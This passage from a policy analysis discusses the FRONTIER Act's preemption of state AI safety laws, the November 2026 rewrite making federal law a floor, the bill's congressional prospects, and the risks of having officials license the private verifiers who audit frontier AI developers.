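The first version of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still regulate child safety, privacy, fraud and their own use of AI. According to Trahan's office, the consumer group Public Knowledge backed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the preemption in this way.

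Although narrower overall than the June draft's freeze, the bill's preemption is broader in two respects. It has no end date, whereas the freeze would have ended after three years. It also protects every AI developer, including those too small to have duties under the bill. A state therefore could not require a safety plan from a laboratory just below the federal threshold, even though no federal law would require one either.

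State legislators of both parties had already objected to the draft. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 of them, from 42 states, signed a letter against the freeze. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier AI bill failed after the White House opposed it. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes him as saying at a debate on 1 December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". On the same panel, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that conflicting state rules cost small businesses the most.

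On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would reverse the main bargain by making federal law a floor, so states could keep rules that protect people better. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not released the full text. A floor is hard to apply where rules differ in kind. A state that required incident reports within 24 hours would clearly be stricter than the federal limit of 72 hours, but a state that required a different sort of audit might be stricter in one way and weaker in another. Companies would also lose the single national rulebook that gave some of them a reason to accept audits.

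Supporters had hoped for a committee hearing in November, but accounts of the bill's progress from the end of that month mention only the rewrite. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The next Congress will probably be friendlier to regulation and less friendly to preemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling. But Democrats alone lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, so a law still requires either Trump's signature or many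 Republican votes.

### Who licenses the auditors

Private verification is meant to avoid an agency that decides which models people may use. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would decide who may judge the developers, which would give them much of the power such an agency would have. The Under Secretary would have to approve every element of a verifier's plan, could revoke the verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, and could order an extra assessment at any time. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department sent the letter that took Fable 5 offline, would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill sets no fixed term for the post.

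How much this matters depends on how many verifiers there are. If ten compete, an official who pressures one gains little, because developers can hire another. If there are only two, a threat to one verifier's licence could worry every large developer at once. There may be few verifiers at first, because few people outside the AI companies have the necessary skills and the bill rightly excludes organisations that depend on the industry. Under the bill, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, would report on competition and independence every year.

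Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. From 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave official standing to the ratings of selected agencies, for many years without a formal published standard for choosing them. Official approval produced a small group, with only three agencies left by the end of 2002, but it did not make them strict. The companies whose bonds they rated chose and paid them, and before the 2008 crisis they gave top grades to mortgage securities that later failed.

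The FRONTIER Act is meant to counter that pressure. A verifier must generally lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, even excessively so, since an unnecessary warning would harm them less than a missed danger. But a developer pays its verifier and could replace it with a more lenient one. Victims of a disaster could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so the threat of lawsuits would add little pressure to be strict.

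An official who licenses verifiers has less direct power than one who licenses models. To block a release, the official would have to persuade the verifier to report an imminent danger, then persuade the Secretary to issue an order with written reasons. More people could refuse, and Congress would have more documents to read. However, the Secretary can use the emergency power without a verifier's consent, and that part of the bill most resembles the gatekeeper accelerationists oppose.
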